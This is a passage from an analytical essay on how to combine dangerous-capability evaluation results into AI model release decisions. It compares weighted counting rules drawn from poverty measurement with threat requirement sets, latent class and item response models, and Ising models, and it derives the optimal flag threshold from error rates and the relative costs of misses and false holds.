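Weights can also give some indicators priority over others. In their book, Alkire and colleagues point out that deprivation in an indicator with a weight of k or more is enough by itself to classify a person as poor. A developer could likewise give an expert panel enough weight to hold a model whatever the automated tests show. In an example from Alkire and Foster, one indicator gets half of the total weight and the rest share the other half. If k is exactly half, a person is poor when deprived either in the main indicator or in all the others. If k is slightly higher, the person must be deprived in the main indicator and at least one other.

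The choice of k can be a value judgement too. Alkire and Foster suggest that the union rule would suit a case where every deprivation is a terrible human rights abuse and the data are highly reliable. Dangerous-capability tests may concern harms nearly that serious, but their results are much less reliable than this requires. Alkire and Foster also allow k to be chosen for practical reasons. A government that wants to concentrate on the poorest tenth of the population can choose the k that brings the headcount closest to 10%. This would be a bad way to set k for release decisions, because the number of models a company is able to hold back has no bearing on how many are dangerous.

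The global index defines being poor as having a score of at least one third, so no further fact could show that its verdict on a household is mistaken. But a flag on a virology test is only evidence about a hidden status, whether the model is dangerous. How much weight the flag deserves is partly a factual question about how well the test separates dangerous models from harmless ones. The remaining value judgement is how many false alarms to accept in order to avoid a miss. A developer that can put numbers on the error rates and on how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss can calculate k instead of choosing it.

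Since any particular cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, Alkire and Foster advise analysts to repeat their calculations with other values. They did this with a 2004 survey of 45,884 American adults, using four indicators (income, health, health insurance and schooling). With k = 2, M₀ was 0.229 for Hispanic adults, 0.122 for African Americans and 0.050 for white adults. The levels changed greatly with k, but the order of the three groups was the same for every k from 1 to 4.

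A verdict on one model can't be robust in that sense. The choice of k would have decided the CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.1, and only a model with no flags, or with all of them, gets the same verdict for every k. A developer can report how far the model was from the cutoff and which scores came close to changing a flag. The global index similarly uses two extra cutoffs, counting people with scores from 20% up to one third as vulnerable to poverty and those with 50% or more as severely poor. In a gate, a score just below k could be a reason for more testing, and one far above it a reason for stronger safeguards.

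### A harm that no count can match

Robustness checks of this kind compare one count with another, so they do not help when the danger has a structure that no count can reproduce.

Suppose an attacker can cause the same harm in two ways. One requires a model with abilities A and B, and the other requires a model with C and D. A model with A and C alone is harmless, because each ability lacks its partner, and so is a model with B and D alone. To keep errors out of the argument, suppose that each test detects its ability perfectly. A weighted count that gives the right verdict in all four cases must satisfy:

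- w_A + w_B ≥ k, to hold a model with A and B
- w_C + w_D ≥ k, to hold a model with C and D
- w_A + w_C < k, to release a model with A and C
- w_B + w_D < k, to release a model with B and D

Adding the first pair of lines shows that the four weights sum to at least 2k, and adding the second pair shows that they sum to less than 2k. This is a contradiction, so no choice of weights and k works. Extra tests do not help, because a test that does not flag the model adds nothing to its score.

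The same contradiction arises when a harm has two stages with alternatives at each, so that the attacker needs either A or B, and also either C or D. A with C is dangerous, and so is B with D, while A with B and C with D are harmless. This gives the same four inequalities with their directions reversed.

Permanyer and Riffe found a case like this in the American survey. Income and schooling both affect a person's capacity to make a living, and a good education may partly compensate for a low income. Good health may likewise compensate for a lack of insurance. On this view, a person is poor if deprived in both income and schooling, or in both health and insurance, but not if deprived in only one from each pair. In a related paper, *Measuring poverty in multidimensional contexts*, Permanyer objects that counting methods assume all pairs of variables are related in the same way, when some are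 substitutes and others complements.

### How much the difference matters in practice

Permanyer and Riffe want analysts to choose from a wider class of rules, restricted only by what they call the Consistency Condition. If one set of deprivations makes a person poor, adding further deprivations must leave that person poor. In a gate, this means that an extra flag can never turn a hold into a release. Every weighted count satisfies the condition. With two or three indicators, every consistent rule can be written as a weighted count, but with four or more, some cannot.

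The gap grows quickly as indicators are added, according to standard totals from the mathematics of yes-or-no functions. With four indicators, weighted counts can reproduce 148 of the 166 consistent rules that do not give everyone the same verdict. With five, they can reproduce 3,285 of 7,579, which is fewer than half. Many of the missing rules would make little sense for any real harm, so these totals are a better guide to what counting excludes than to how often a developer would need an excluded rule.

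Permanyer and Riffe used the household data on the 45,884 American adults to compare the count with k = 2 to their rule based on pairs. Under both rules, 7.1% of adults were poor and 83.9% were not. The remaining 9% were poor under the count but not under the pair rule, and among Hispanic adults this share was 20%. Switching from the count to the pair rule therefore reclassified more than half of the people the count had identified as poor.

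They then applied the global index's indicators to 761,909 households in 48 developing countries. Their strict rule counted a household as poor only if it was deprived in every indicator of at least one dimension, meaning both health indicators, both education indicators or all six living-standards indicators. A looser version required only four of the six living-standards indicators. On average, the strict rule classified about 24% of households differently from the official rule, and the looser one about 13%. In some countries, the strict rule classified more than half of households differently.

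The paper's abstract gives a higher figure of around 30%, which comes from comparing the two alternatives with counts across all weights for the three dimensions and all values of k. The average disagreement was 27% for the strict rule and 32% for the looser one. These averages include counts that nobody would choose, such as those with k close to zero, so 24% and 13% are better guides to the effect of replacing a rule actually in use.

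Part of this disagreement arises because the strict rule is harder to meet. Every household that is poor under the strict rule also reaches the official cutoff, so all of the 24% are households that the strict rule removes from the poor. Raising k would make the count stricter too, but would not remove the disagreement. Even at the best values of k, the median disagreement across different weights was about 15% with the strict rule and 25% with the looser one. The disagreement does not show that the count is wrong, because Permanyer and Riffe chose the alternatives as reasonable ways to define poverty, and there is no independent record of who was really poor.

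Rankings of countries barely changed. The official rule's results correlated with the alternatives' at 0.95 for the strict rule and 0.98 for the looser one. A statistician comparing countries could reasonably keep the simpler method. But the choice of rule mattered much more for deciding whether a particular household gets help, and a release gate is more like that decision.

### Requirement sets for threats

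Threats from AI often have this structure of alternatives. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security company Irregular, describes a method that tests a capability at several levels of difficulty. Irregular runs each test several times and plots the success rate against difficulty. It takes the difficulty at which success falls to a preset rate, such as 10%, as the model's level for that capability.

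The next step is to compare these levels with the threat. An attacker can usually carry out a threat with any of several combinations of capabilities, each with its own minimum requirements. According to Irregular, a model poses the risk if it meets all the requirements for at least one combination. Its example is an AI agent that attacks large corporate networks autonomously. A model that can only write targeted deceptive emails (spear-phishing) is irrelevant to this threat. If the model also has basic knowledge of how to exploit software flaws and move between machines inside a network, the risk changes dramatically.

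Requirement sets can reproduce every rule in Permanyer and Riffe's wider class. Permanyer and Riffe prove that a consistent rule is fully determined by its smallest sufficient combinations, and each requirement set is one such combination. If one pathway needs basic skill at an ability and another needs advanced skill, the developer can set two cutoffs for that ability and treat the results as separate flags.

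For an example of what a count would get wrong, suppose the tests are again perfect and a model is dangerous if it can both write phishing emails (A) and move through a network (B), or both find flaws in servers (C) and exploit them (D). No other pair is dangerous.

| Rule | Harmless combinations held | Dangerous combinations released |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count, k = 2 | AC, AD, BC, BD | None |
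| Plain count, k = 3 | None | AB, CD |
| Weights 3, 1, 2, 2 for A to D, k = 4 | AC, AD | None |
| Weights 3, 3, 2, 2 for A to D, k = 6 | None | CD |
| Requirement sets | None | None |

The plain count with k = 2 holds four harmless combinations. The weights 3, 1, 2, 2 reduce that to two, the fewest possible without missing a dangerous pair. If AB and CD both reach k, the four weights add up to at least 2k, so at least one of AC and BD must also reach k, as must at least one of AD and BC.

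### The case for counting anyway

Errors in real tests narrow the gap. Suppose each test detects its ability with probability 0.8, gives a false alarm with probability 0.1 and errs independently of the others. If a model has A and B but neither C nor D, a gate based on requirement sets holds it about 64% of the time, because the tests for A and B usually both have to succeed. A plain count with k = 2 holds it about 70% of the time, since a false alarm on C or D can make up for a miss. But the count also holds a model that has only A and C, and is therefore harmless, about 70% of the time, compared with about 15% for the requirement sets.

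So the count catches a few more dangerous models but also holds back many more harmless ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how common the harmless combinations are and how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to hold back a harmless one. If models tend to acquire all four abilities at about the same time, few will have A and C but not B or D, and the mismatch between the count and the actual danger will seldom matter.

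A list of requirement sets can also be incomplete. If attackers discover that A and C are enough, a gate with only the two original pathways will usually release a model that has those abilities. A count with k = 2 would usually hold it, even though nobody had thought of the pathway. Irregular's method doesn't cover how to build threat models, and Irregular recommends tailoring them to each organisation, so two careful developers could produce different lists. Requirement sets also put more weight on the last missing requirement, and the earlier critic of the CB-2 verdicts saw a bias towards release in that weighting.

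Counting is usually defended as simple and transparent. Alkire and colleagues cite the practicality and policy appeal of counting methods, and warn that intricate weights are hard to interpret. Counting is simpler than using requirement sets but not much more transparent, since a developer that uses requirement sets can name the pathway that a model completed. Applying the official poverty rule means adding up the weights and comparing the total with one third, whereas the same rule written as a list of smallest sufficient combinations would have 87 entries. Few people would check such a list, and a disagreement about one entry would be hard to settle without reopening others.

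Permanyer and Riffe think this simplicity sacrifices too much. They see merit in how their approach forces analysts to think about what it means to be deprived in several ways at once, but they admit that their rules can go wrong. If there are two groups of five indicators and a rule requires deprivation in all five indicators of at least one group, a person deprived in four from each group would not count as poor, despite eight deprivations out of ten.

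Their looser alternative counts within living standards and uses combinations elsewhere. A developer could compromise in the same way by running several tests of each ability, using a count to decide whether the model has that ability, and then applying requirement sets to the abilities. With three tests per ability and a cutoff of two flags, the chance of detecting an ability rises from 80% to about 90% if the tests err independently. The gate would then hold the model with A and B about 80% of the time and the harmless model with A and C about 5% of the time. This would take twelve tests instead of four, and the improvement would be smaller if the three tests of an ability tended to fail together.

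## How does a latent-variable model infer a hidden status from correlated results?

An unweighted count treats every flag the same, even if one test is often wrong or two tests make the same mistakes. A developer using a latent-variable model estimates the tests' error rates from past results, then uses them to calculate how likely a new AI model is to be dangerous.

### From a table of results to a probability

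The input is a table with a row for each AI model and a column for each evaluation. In the simplest case, each cell holds a 1 for a flag or a 0 for a clean result. The table has no column for the hidden status.

The analyst then assumes a structure, which can be drawn as a graph with the hidden status at the top and an arrow from it to each indicator below. No arrows run between the indicators because the basic model, like the running example, assumes independent errors, which statisticians call conditional independence. Kistermann, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks*, call this kind of structure a common-cause model.

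Some researchers think of poverty in the same way. *Poverty and measurement theory principles*, a chapter of an online book on measuring poverty, defines poverty as a lack of resources over time and treats deprivations as its consequence. The arrows therefore run from poverty to deprivations such as a lack of electricity or schooling. Under the dual-cutoff rule, being poor consists of having enough deprivations, so the arrows would run from the deprivations to poverty.

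The analyst uses the table and the assumed structure to estimate how common the hidden status is and how strongly each indicator depends on it. The output for each AI model is a probability of being dangerous or a position on a scale of ability.

### Two hidden groups

In a latent class model, every AI model belongs to one of two hidden groups, here dangerous and harmless. Each test has a sensitivity (Se), the probability that it flags a dangerous model, and a specificity (Sp), the probability that it clears a harmless one. If π is the share of dangerous models, the probability of a particular pattern of results is

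P(pattern) = π × D + (1 − π) × H

D is the probability that a dangerous model produces the observed pattern of results, and H is the probability that a harmless model does. If the tests' errors are independent, each is a product with one factor per test. In D, the factor is the test's sensitivity, Se, for a flag and 1 − Se for a clean result. In H, it is 1 − Sp for a flag and Sp for a clean result, where Sp is the test's specificity. If a proportion π of models is dangerous, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model with this pattern is dangerous as πD / (πD + (1 − π)H).

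In the running example, Se is 0.8, Sp is 0.9 and π is 0.1. Suppose a candidate has three flags and two clean results:

- D = 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.02048
- H = 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.00081
- P(dangerous) = 0.002048 / (0.002048 + 0.000729) ≈ 74%

With only two flags, the probability would be 7%.

### Estimating error rates without knowing the truth

The running example supplies the error rates, but a real developer has to estimate them without knowing which models are dangerous. This is possible because, if errors are independent within each group, tests can be correlated only through the hidden status. The covariance between two tests, a measure of how much they vary together, is then

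π(1 − π) × (Se₁ + Sp₁ − 1) × (Se₂ + Sp₂ − 1)

In the running example, the covariance between two tests is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0441. A useless test flags both groups equally often, so its factor in this product is zero and it is uncorrelated with every other test. A test that agrees strongly with the others gets a high estimated accuracy.

The analyst needs at least three tests. Two tests produce four patterns of results, but only three of the patterns' shares are independent because the shares add up to 1. There are five unknowns, namely π and two error rates for each test. With three tests, there are seven independent shares and seven unknowns. With five tests, there are 31 independent shares and 11 unknowns, so the analyst can use the extra shares to check the assumptions.

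Analysts often find the estimates by expectation-maximisation. The analyst starts by guessing the error rates and uses them to compute the probability that each AI model is dangerous. The analyst then re-estimates the error rates, counting a model with a probability of 74% as 0.74 of a dangerous model and 0.26 of a harmless one. These two calculations are repeated until the numbers barely change.

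Even then, the model can't identify which group is the dangerous one, because swapping the two groups and their error rates leaves the probability of every pattern unchanged. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, rule out the swapped version by requiring each test to be at least as likely to come out positive when the condition is present as when it is absent.

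Medicine has used these models where no perfect test exists. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, reanalysed data on 320 adults with fever at a hospital in north-east Thailand who had taken five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. One test was culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacteria, and the other four were blood tests for antibodies. The basic latent class model estimated culture's sensitivity at only 61%. Researchers who treated culture as perfect would therefore have counted many correct positives on the blood tests as false alarms. A developer that treats an expert panel's verdict as the truth could misjudge its automated tests in the same way.

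### A scale instead of two groups

An item response model represents ability as a position θ on a continuous scale. In the two-parameter logistic form, the probability that a test flags a model is

P(flag) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A test's difficulty b is the ability at which it has a 50% chance of raising a flag. Its discrimination a measures how sharply that chance rises with ability around that point. If all tests have the same discrimination, this is called the Rasch model.

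Suppose AI models' abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and two tests each have a difficulty of 1. The table shows how often each test flags models of different abilities.

| Ability θ | Discrimination a = 2 | Discrimination a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 38% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 62% |

A flag on the first test is much better evidence of high ability than a flag on the second.

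Difficulty also accounts for saturated tests. A test with a difficulty of −1 and a discrimination of 2 flags 98% of models with an ability of 1 and almost all models with an ability of 2, so a flag on it does little to tell these models apart.

The latent-variable model produces a position with a range of uncertainty, like the score of Mythos 5.1 on Anthropic's capability index. Kistermann and colleagues explain that the analyst can also include several abilities, with a separate discrimination for each ability on each test. That would suit a threat for which virology knowledge and laboratory planning do not always occur together.

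An item response model places AI models on a scale, and the developer must choose a cutoff on it to define a dangerous group. Test results within each group are then not independent. AI models just above the cutoff tend to be missed by several tests at once, and those far above it tend to trigger all of them. Keddie and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, where severe cases of a disease are often easier to detect, so the tests agree more than the basic latent class model allows.

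### Tests that err together

A random-effects latent class model keeps the two groups but adds a second hidden quantity s, which also has an arrow to each indicator. Among dangerous models, the log-odds of a flag (the natural logarithm of the odds) on test j are

αⱼ + βⱼs

The analyst assumes that the shared factor s follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. αⱼ sets the test's sensitivity for a typical dangerous model, and βⱼ sets how much s changes that sensitivity. If every βⱼ is zero, the errors are independent again. Harmless models have their own α and β because shared false alarms and shared misses may have different causes.

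Weak elicitation is a plausible interpretation of s. Suppose five tests each detect a typical dangerous model 80% of the time and β is 1. For a dangerous model with s = −1, each test's sensitivity falls to 60%. The chance that all five miss it is then 1.1%, compared with 0.03% for a typical dangerous model. The analyst never observes s, so the calculation averages over all its possible values.

Keddie and colleagues added shared factors to their model for melioidosis, which allowed the four blood tests to err together among both infected and uninfected patients. The estimated specificity of one blood test fell from 87% to 76%, and the estimated sensitivity of culture rose from 61% to 67%. The basic model had probably classified some shared false positives as real infections. The model with shared factors in both groups also fitted the data best. It predicted that 58 patients would test negative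 on all five tests, closer to the actual 60 than the basic model's 55.

A single shared factor can still misrepresent which tests err together. Suppose two virology tests share one flaw and two planning tests share another. To make each pair err together, all four tests need a β above zero, but then the virology tests also err together with the planning tests. In *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025) compare a single-factor model with one that gives each pair of tests its own correlation within each group. In simulations where the correlations varied a lot between pairs, the single-factor model sometimes did worse than assuming independence. The more flexible model did better overall, but with five tests it needs ten correlations for each group, one per pair.

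### What a second flag is worth

The effect of shared error is easiest to see with two tests. The odds that a candidate is dangerous start at 1 to 9. Each test is eight times as likely to flag a dangerous model as a harmless one (0.8 / 0.1), so the first flag raises the odds to 8 to 9, or a probability of 47%. If the second test errs independently of the first, its flag multiplies the odds by eight again, raising them to 64 to 9, or 88%.

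Now suppose the tests are near-duplicates, with a correlation of 0.9 within each group. Okkaoglu and colleagues represent such a pair by adding a covariance term to the probability that both tests are positive:

- Dangerous: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.144 = 0.784
- Harmless: 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.081 = 0.091

The second test now flags 98% (0.784 / 0.8) of the dangerous models that the first test flagged, and 91% (0.091 / 0.1) of the harmless ones. The second flag therefore multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by only 1.08, raising the probability from 47% to 49%.

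| Results | Probability of danger, independent errors | Probability of danger, near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| First test flags, second not yet run | 47% | 47% |
| Both flag | 88% | 49% |
| One flags, one is clean | 16% | 16% |
| Both are clean | 0.5% | 2.2% |

A second clean result is also weaker evidence when the evaluations' errors are correlated. If the evaluations are near-duplicates, a candidate with two clean results is about four times as likely to be dangerous as it would be if the errors were independent.

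The result also depends on whether the tests share errors on harmless models or on dangerous ones. If they share false alarms, perhaps because the answers to both tests leaked into the training data, but err independently on dangerous models, the second flag slightly lowers the probability that the model is dangerous, from 47% to 44%. This is because two flags are fairly typical of a harmless model trained on the answers.

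An analyst who knows each test's exact error rates can still reach the wrong conclusion by ignoring errors the tests share. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) study how to combine yes-or-no votes from AI judges in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*. In one of their examples with three judges, an analyst who has the correct error rates but assumes the judges' errors are independent becomes almost certain of the wrong answer.

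### Linking the indicators directly

Another approach is to leave out the hidden node and draw links between the indicators themselves. A graph of this kind, with links that have no direction, is a Markov random field. For yes-or-no indicators, the usual version is the Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets. The probability of a pattern x₁, …, xₙ is proportional to

e^(Σ μᵢxᵢ + Σ σᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ)

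The first sum runs over the indicators and the second over the pairs. Each μᵢ sets how common a flag on test i is when all the other tests are clean. The link σᵢⱼ is positive if, with the other results fixed, flags on tests i and j tend to occur together, and negative if they tend not to. If it is zero, the two tests are independent given the other results.

Ten indicators have 1,024 possible patterns of results, so a complete description of their joint results needs 1,023 numbers. The Ising model needs only 55 (ten tendencies and 45 links) because it leaves out effects that involve three or more indicators at once.

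The fitted graph gives only the probability of each pattern of results. It might show that flags on two hacking tests almost always occur together, but it does not identify which patterns belong to dangerous models. To identify those, the analyst has to add a hidden status or a decision rule.

### Poverty in Guinea and Ecuador

In *Graphical Representation of Multidimensional Poverty*, García Arancibia and Girela (2023) fitted Ising models to the ten indicators of the global poverty index. They used 24,215 observations from Guinea, where 66% of people are poor by the index, and 109,694 from Ecuador, where 5% are. They estimated the links between indicators by predicting each deprivation from the other nine in a set of connected logistic regressions. A penalty set many weak links to exactly zero.

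They compared the graphs with redundancy and Cramér's V, two common measures that each cover one pair of indicators at a time. Redundancy is the share of people with the less common of two deprivations who also have the other. Cramér's V is a general measure of association.

Redundancy was misleading for cooking fuel in Guinea, where 97.5% of people cook with solid fuels and so count as deprived. Since so few people have cleaner fuel, at least 94% of those deprived in nutrition must also be deprived in cooking fuel, even if the two are unrelated. Cooking fuel therefore looked redundant with almost every other indicator, although the graph showed little or no link between it and most of them.

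The graph also showed links that the simpler measures, redundancy and Cramér's V, missed. In Ecuador, lack of schooling and lack of assets had a link of 1.44, which means that one deprivation multiplies the odds of the other by about four when the remaining indicators stay the same. In Guinea, assets and cooking fuel had a negative link of −1.00. García Arancibia and Girela suggest that households with few assets may compensate with better fuel, but this is speculative, and the estimate depends on the 2.5% of people who have cleaner fuel.

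Links can also differ between groups. In Guinea, the link between poor housing and lack of electricity was stronger in cities than in the countryside. García Arancibia and Girela's estimates for Ecuador do not support their conclusion that several links become negative among people with very low incomes. The link between schooling and assets, for example, falls only from 1.44 to about 1.27. In a gate, a similar comparison could show whether two tests are more closely linked among models from one developer than among models from another.

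García Arancibia and Girela chose not to use factor analysis, partly because it treats poverty as a hidden cause of the deprivations, a view some researchers reject. Their graph doesn't assume a hidden cause, but it can't rule one out. Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, prove that the same Ising model can represent indicators with a hidden common cause, indicators that affect one another, or indicators that jointly produce a common effect.

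When every pair has the same positive link σ, the links are equivalent to a hidden cause. Together they contribute a factor of e^(σS²/2), where S is the number of flags, apart from a small adjustment to each μ. This factor is also the average of e^(zS√σ) when z is a standard normal variable. The analyst can therefore replace all the links with a hidden z that raises or lowers the log-odds of every flag together, and each pattern keeps the same probability. The result is a version of the Rasch model. Kistermann and colleagues explain that with unequal links, the equivalent model may need several hidden quantities.

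Electricity plausibly has a direct effect on assets, since a refrigerator is of little use without power. For AI evaluations, a developer would have to find out by experiment, for example by improving the elicitation and checking whether all the scores rise together.

### Adding the hidden status to the graph

Balasubramanian and colleagues put a hidden status back into the Ising model by giving each group its own tendencies μ and links σ. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a model is dangerous are then

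constant + Σ Δμᵢxᵢ + Σ Δσᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

Each Δ is the value for dangerous models minus the value for harmless ones, and the constant includes the log-odds before testing. If the links are the same in both groups, the second sum disappears and the evidence reduces to a weighted count of flags. If the links differ, a pair of flags can count for more or less than the sum of their separate weights.

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested this with six AI judges on three tasks, without using the correct answers to fit the statistical model. A weighted vote that assumed independence correctly judged whether a passage answered a question 82% of the time, whether a comment was toxic 72% of the time, and whether a summary was accurate 61% of the time. The Ising model with separate links for each group scored 90%, 79% and 68%. They fitted it to 1,000 to 3,000 items per task, but a developer has results for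 far fewer AI models.

### What the analyst still has to choose

The analyst has to decide how many groups or abilities to include and which tests may err together. Standard checks are a poor guide to the second choice. Okkaoglu and colleagues simulated four tests of which only the first two shared errors, then fitted the basic model, which assumes independence. A common check for correlations that the fitted model leaves unexplained flagged the correct pair only 12% of the time and the third and fourth tests 65% of the time. This probably happens because agreement between the first two tests inflates their estimated accuracy in the basic model, which leaves the agreement between the other two unexplained. A developer would do better to ask which evaluations share questions, prompts or graders.

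A Bayesian analysis also needs a prior for each unknown, a distribution describing which values are plausible before the analyst sees the data. Keddie and colleagues used a prior that gave the specificity of each blood test a 95% chance of being above 55%. Priors on the shared factor are harder to judge. According to Cerullo and colleagues, the one Keddie and colleagues chose implies a typical within-group correlation of 0.23, with a 95% range from 0 to 0.82. Cerullo and colleagues criticise the lack of any justification for it. With little data, the choice of prior can noticeably affect the answer.

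The analyst must then connect the hidden groups or scale to the capability threshold. A latent class model finds the two groups that best explain the results, but these might be old and new AI models, when only some of the new ones exceed the threshold. The analyst can reduce this risk by including some AI models whose status is known from stronger evidence, such as a large uplift trial.

Someone has to choose the point on a continuous scale that counts as dangerous. Poverty researchers face the same problem, and according to *Poverty and measurement theory principles*, some of them set the line without theoretical justification. The sociologist Peter Townsend proposed the more principled approach of looking for the level of resources below which deprivation rises sharply. A developer could similarly look for the ability level at which AI models start to give people much more help in uplift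 trials.

The developer also needs to decide when to update the estimates. As Alkire and colleagues note, the results of statistical methods depend on the dataset, which makes comparisons over time difficult. If a developer refits the statistical model after every release, an AI model's probability of being dangerous can change even though nobody has tested it again. The developer can prevent this by fixing the estimates before testing a candidate, but fixed estimates become outdated as the evaluations and AI models change.

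## When do the two methods give the same verdict?

In the simplest case, a developer that makes all these estimates and computes the probability of danger ends up with a counting rule, and the calculation gives the value of k.

### From probabilities to a count

In the simplest case, every AI model is either dangerous or harmless, and the tests' errors are independent within each group. Every test flags a dangerous model with the same probability s (its sensitivity) and a harmless one with the same probability f (one minus its specificity).

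Suppose c of the n tests flag a candidate. A dangerous model produces that exact pattern with probability s^c × (1 − s)^(n−c), and a harmless one with probability f^c × (1 − f)^(n−c). If a share π of candidates is dangerous, Bayes' rule gives

odds of danger = π/(1 − π) × (s/f)^c × ((1 − s)/(1 − f))^(n−c)

The number of flags appears in this formula, but which tests raised them does not. Changing one clean result to a flag multiplies the odds by

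s(1 − f) / (f(1 − s))

This is greater than 1 whenever the tests flag dangerous models more often than harmless ones. The odds of danger therefore rise with every flag, so holding models above some probability of danger is the same as holding models with at least k flags. No other rule based on the same flags has a lower expected loss, because this one picks the verdict with the lower expected loss for every pattern of flags.

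The result generalises Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) contains a short proof that majority rule makes the fewest errors when an odd number of voters are independent and equally accurate and both answers are equally likely beforehand. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about combining answers from equally accurate language models. Release decisions are rarely so symmetrical, because dangerous models may be uncommon and missing one may be much worse than a false alarm. The best rule is still a count, but the threshold k need not be a majority.

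### Calculating k

In the running example, s is 0.8, f is 0.1 and one candidate in ten is dangerous, so after c flags out of five

odds of danger = (1/9) × 8^c × (2/9)^(5−c)

Let P be the probability of danger. Releasing the model has an expected loss of P times the loss from a miss. Holding it has an expected loss of (1 − P) times the loss from a false hold, which is a false alarm by the whole gate. Holding has the lower expected loss when the odds of danger, P/(1 − P), exceed the loss from a false hold divided by the loss from a miss.

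If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false hold, the developer should hold the release when the odds that the model is dangerous exceed 1/20, or 0.05. One flag gives odds of 0.002 and two give 0.08, so the developer should hold at two or more flags (k = 2). If the two errors are equally bad, the odds must exceed 1, which takes three flags (k = 3).

| Flags | Odds of danger | Probability of danger | This number is the best k if a miss costs |
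|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00006 | 0.006% | Over 16,600 times a false hold |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 461 to 16,600 times |
| 2 | 0.08 | 7% | 13 to 461 times |
| 3 | 2.8 | 74% | 0.36 to 13 times |
| 4 | 101 | 99% | 0.01 to 0.36 times |
| 5 | 3,641 | 99.97% | 0.0003 to 0.01 times |

The ranges in the last column are wide, so a developer often needs only a rough idea of how much worse a miss is than a false hold. One that can't decide between 20 and 200 times as bad gets k = 2 either way. Conversely, with these tests, a developer that adopts the union rule is acting as if a miss were at least 461 times as bad as a false hold. That ratio may be reasonable if a miss could be catastrophic, but the developer should be willing to defend it.

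The boundary is at 13 because lowering k from 3 to 2 adds about 13 false holds for each miss it prevents. Among 1,000 candidates, 100 of them dangerous, a gate with k = 3 misses 5.8 dangerous models on average and holds 7.7 harmless ones, while a gate with k = 2 misses 0.7 and holds 73.

In general, if a miss costs R times as much as a false hold, k is the smallest whole number that is at least

[ln((1 − π)/π) + n × ln((1 − f)/(1 − s)) − ln R] / ln[s(1 − f)/(f(1 − s))]

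In the running example, this expression is 1.88 when R is 20 and 2.71 when R is 1, which round up to 2 and 3.

So a change in the error rates, the prevalence or R can change k. With R at 20, k would rise from 2 to 3 if only one candidate in 100 were dangerous. With R at 1, k would rise from 3 to 4 if every test were weaker, with s at 0.6 and f at 0.3.

The best k also depends on the number of tests. With ten tests as good as the original five, the best k for R = 20 is 4. A developer that went from five tests to ten and left k at 2 would hold a model with two flags and eight clean results, even though such a model has a 0.004% chance of being dangerous.

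### When some tests are better than others

If the tests differ in accuracy, it matters which ones raise the flags. Taking logarithms of the odds turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of danger = constant + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is 1 for a flag and 0 for a clean result, and each test's weight is

w = ln[s(1 − f) / (f(1 − s))]

The constant contains the log-odds before testing and the effect of a clean result on every test. The best rule is therefore a weighted count with a cutoff, which has the same form as the dual-cutoff rule. A test with s = 0.8 and f = 0.1 has a weight of 3.58, and one with s = 0.6 and f = 0.3 has a weight of 1.25.

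Researchers in several fields have derived versions of this rule. In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, Shapley and Grofman considered independent judges choosing between two equally likely answers. A judge who is right with probability p should have a weight proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)). The formula above gives the same result when s and 1 − f both equal p. Engineers face the same problem when several sensors each report whether they detect a target. *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* describes Chair and Varshney's solution, in which the weights depend on each sensor's probabilities of error.

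Suppose two of the five tests have the usual error rates and the other three are weak, with s = 0.6 and f = 0.3. Suppose also that one candidate in ten is dangerous and that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false hold. The developer should then hold a model if its weighted count is at least 3.89.

| Tests that raise a flag | Plain count | Weighted count | Probability of danger | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
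| Two weak | 2 | 2.51 | 1.2% | Release |
| One accurate | 1 | 3.58 | 3.6% | Release |
| Three weak | 3 | 3.76 | 4.2% | Release |
| One accurate, one weak | 2 | 4.84 | 11% | Hold |
| Two accurate | 2 | 7.17 | 57% | Hold |

A model with two flags can thus have a 1% or a 57% chance of being dangerous. Here the weighted rule is equivalent to holding a model if an accurate test and at least one other test flag it.

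Ignoring the weights leads to worse decisions in this example. Among 1,000 candidates, the best plain count (k = 2) misses 3.5 dangerous models and holds 273 harmless ones, while the weighted count misses 6.0 and holds 115. If each miss counts as 20 false holds, the totals are 342 for the plain count and 236 for the weighted one. Running only the two accurate tests, and holding any model that either one flags, gives a total of 251, so counting the three weak tests equally is worse than not running them.

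One test can also be so accurate that it should decide alone. Suppose a developer adds an expert panel to the three weak tests, and the panel flags 95% of dangerous models and 2% of harmless ones. If each kind of error is as harmful as before and dangerous models are as common, the best rule is to follow the panel, whatever the other tests show. In its CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic sided with the experts over three automated flags. A developer that gives its experts this much weight needs evidence that they are much more accurate than the tests.

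People who disagree about costs can still agree on the weights, because the costs and the prior probability affect only the cutoff, as Dietrich (2006) points out in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures*. Dietrich derives the weighted rule from a principle called Epistemic Monotonicity, which requires neither costs nor a prior. In a release gate, the principle means that if one set of results leads to a hold, any other set that makes danger at least as probable must also lead to a hold. A developer and a regulator who accept this principle and the same error rates will rank all possible results in the same order and can disagree only about the cutoff.

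### Weights for evidence and weights for values

Alkire and Foster's weights express how much each deprivation matters, so better data on the survey's accuracy would not change them. A latent-variable model instead weights each flag by how strongly it indicates danger, so new data on a test's error rates should change the weight of its flag.

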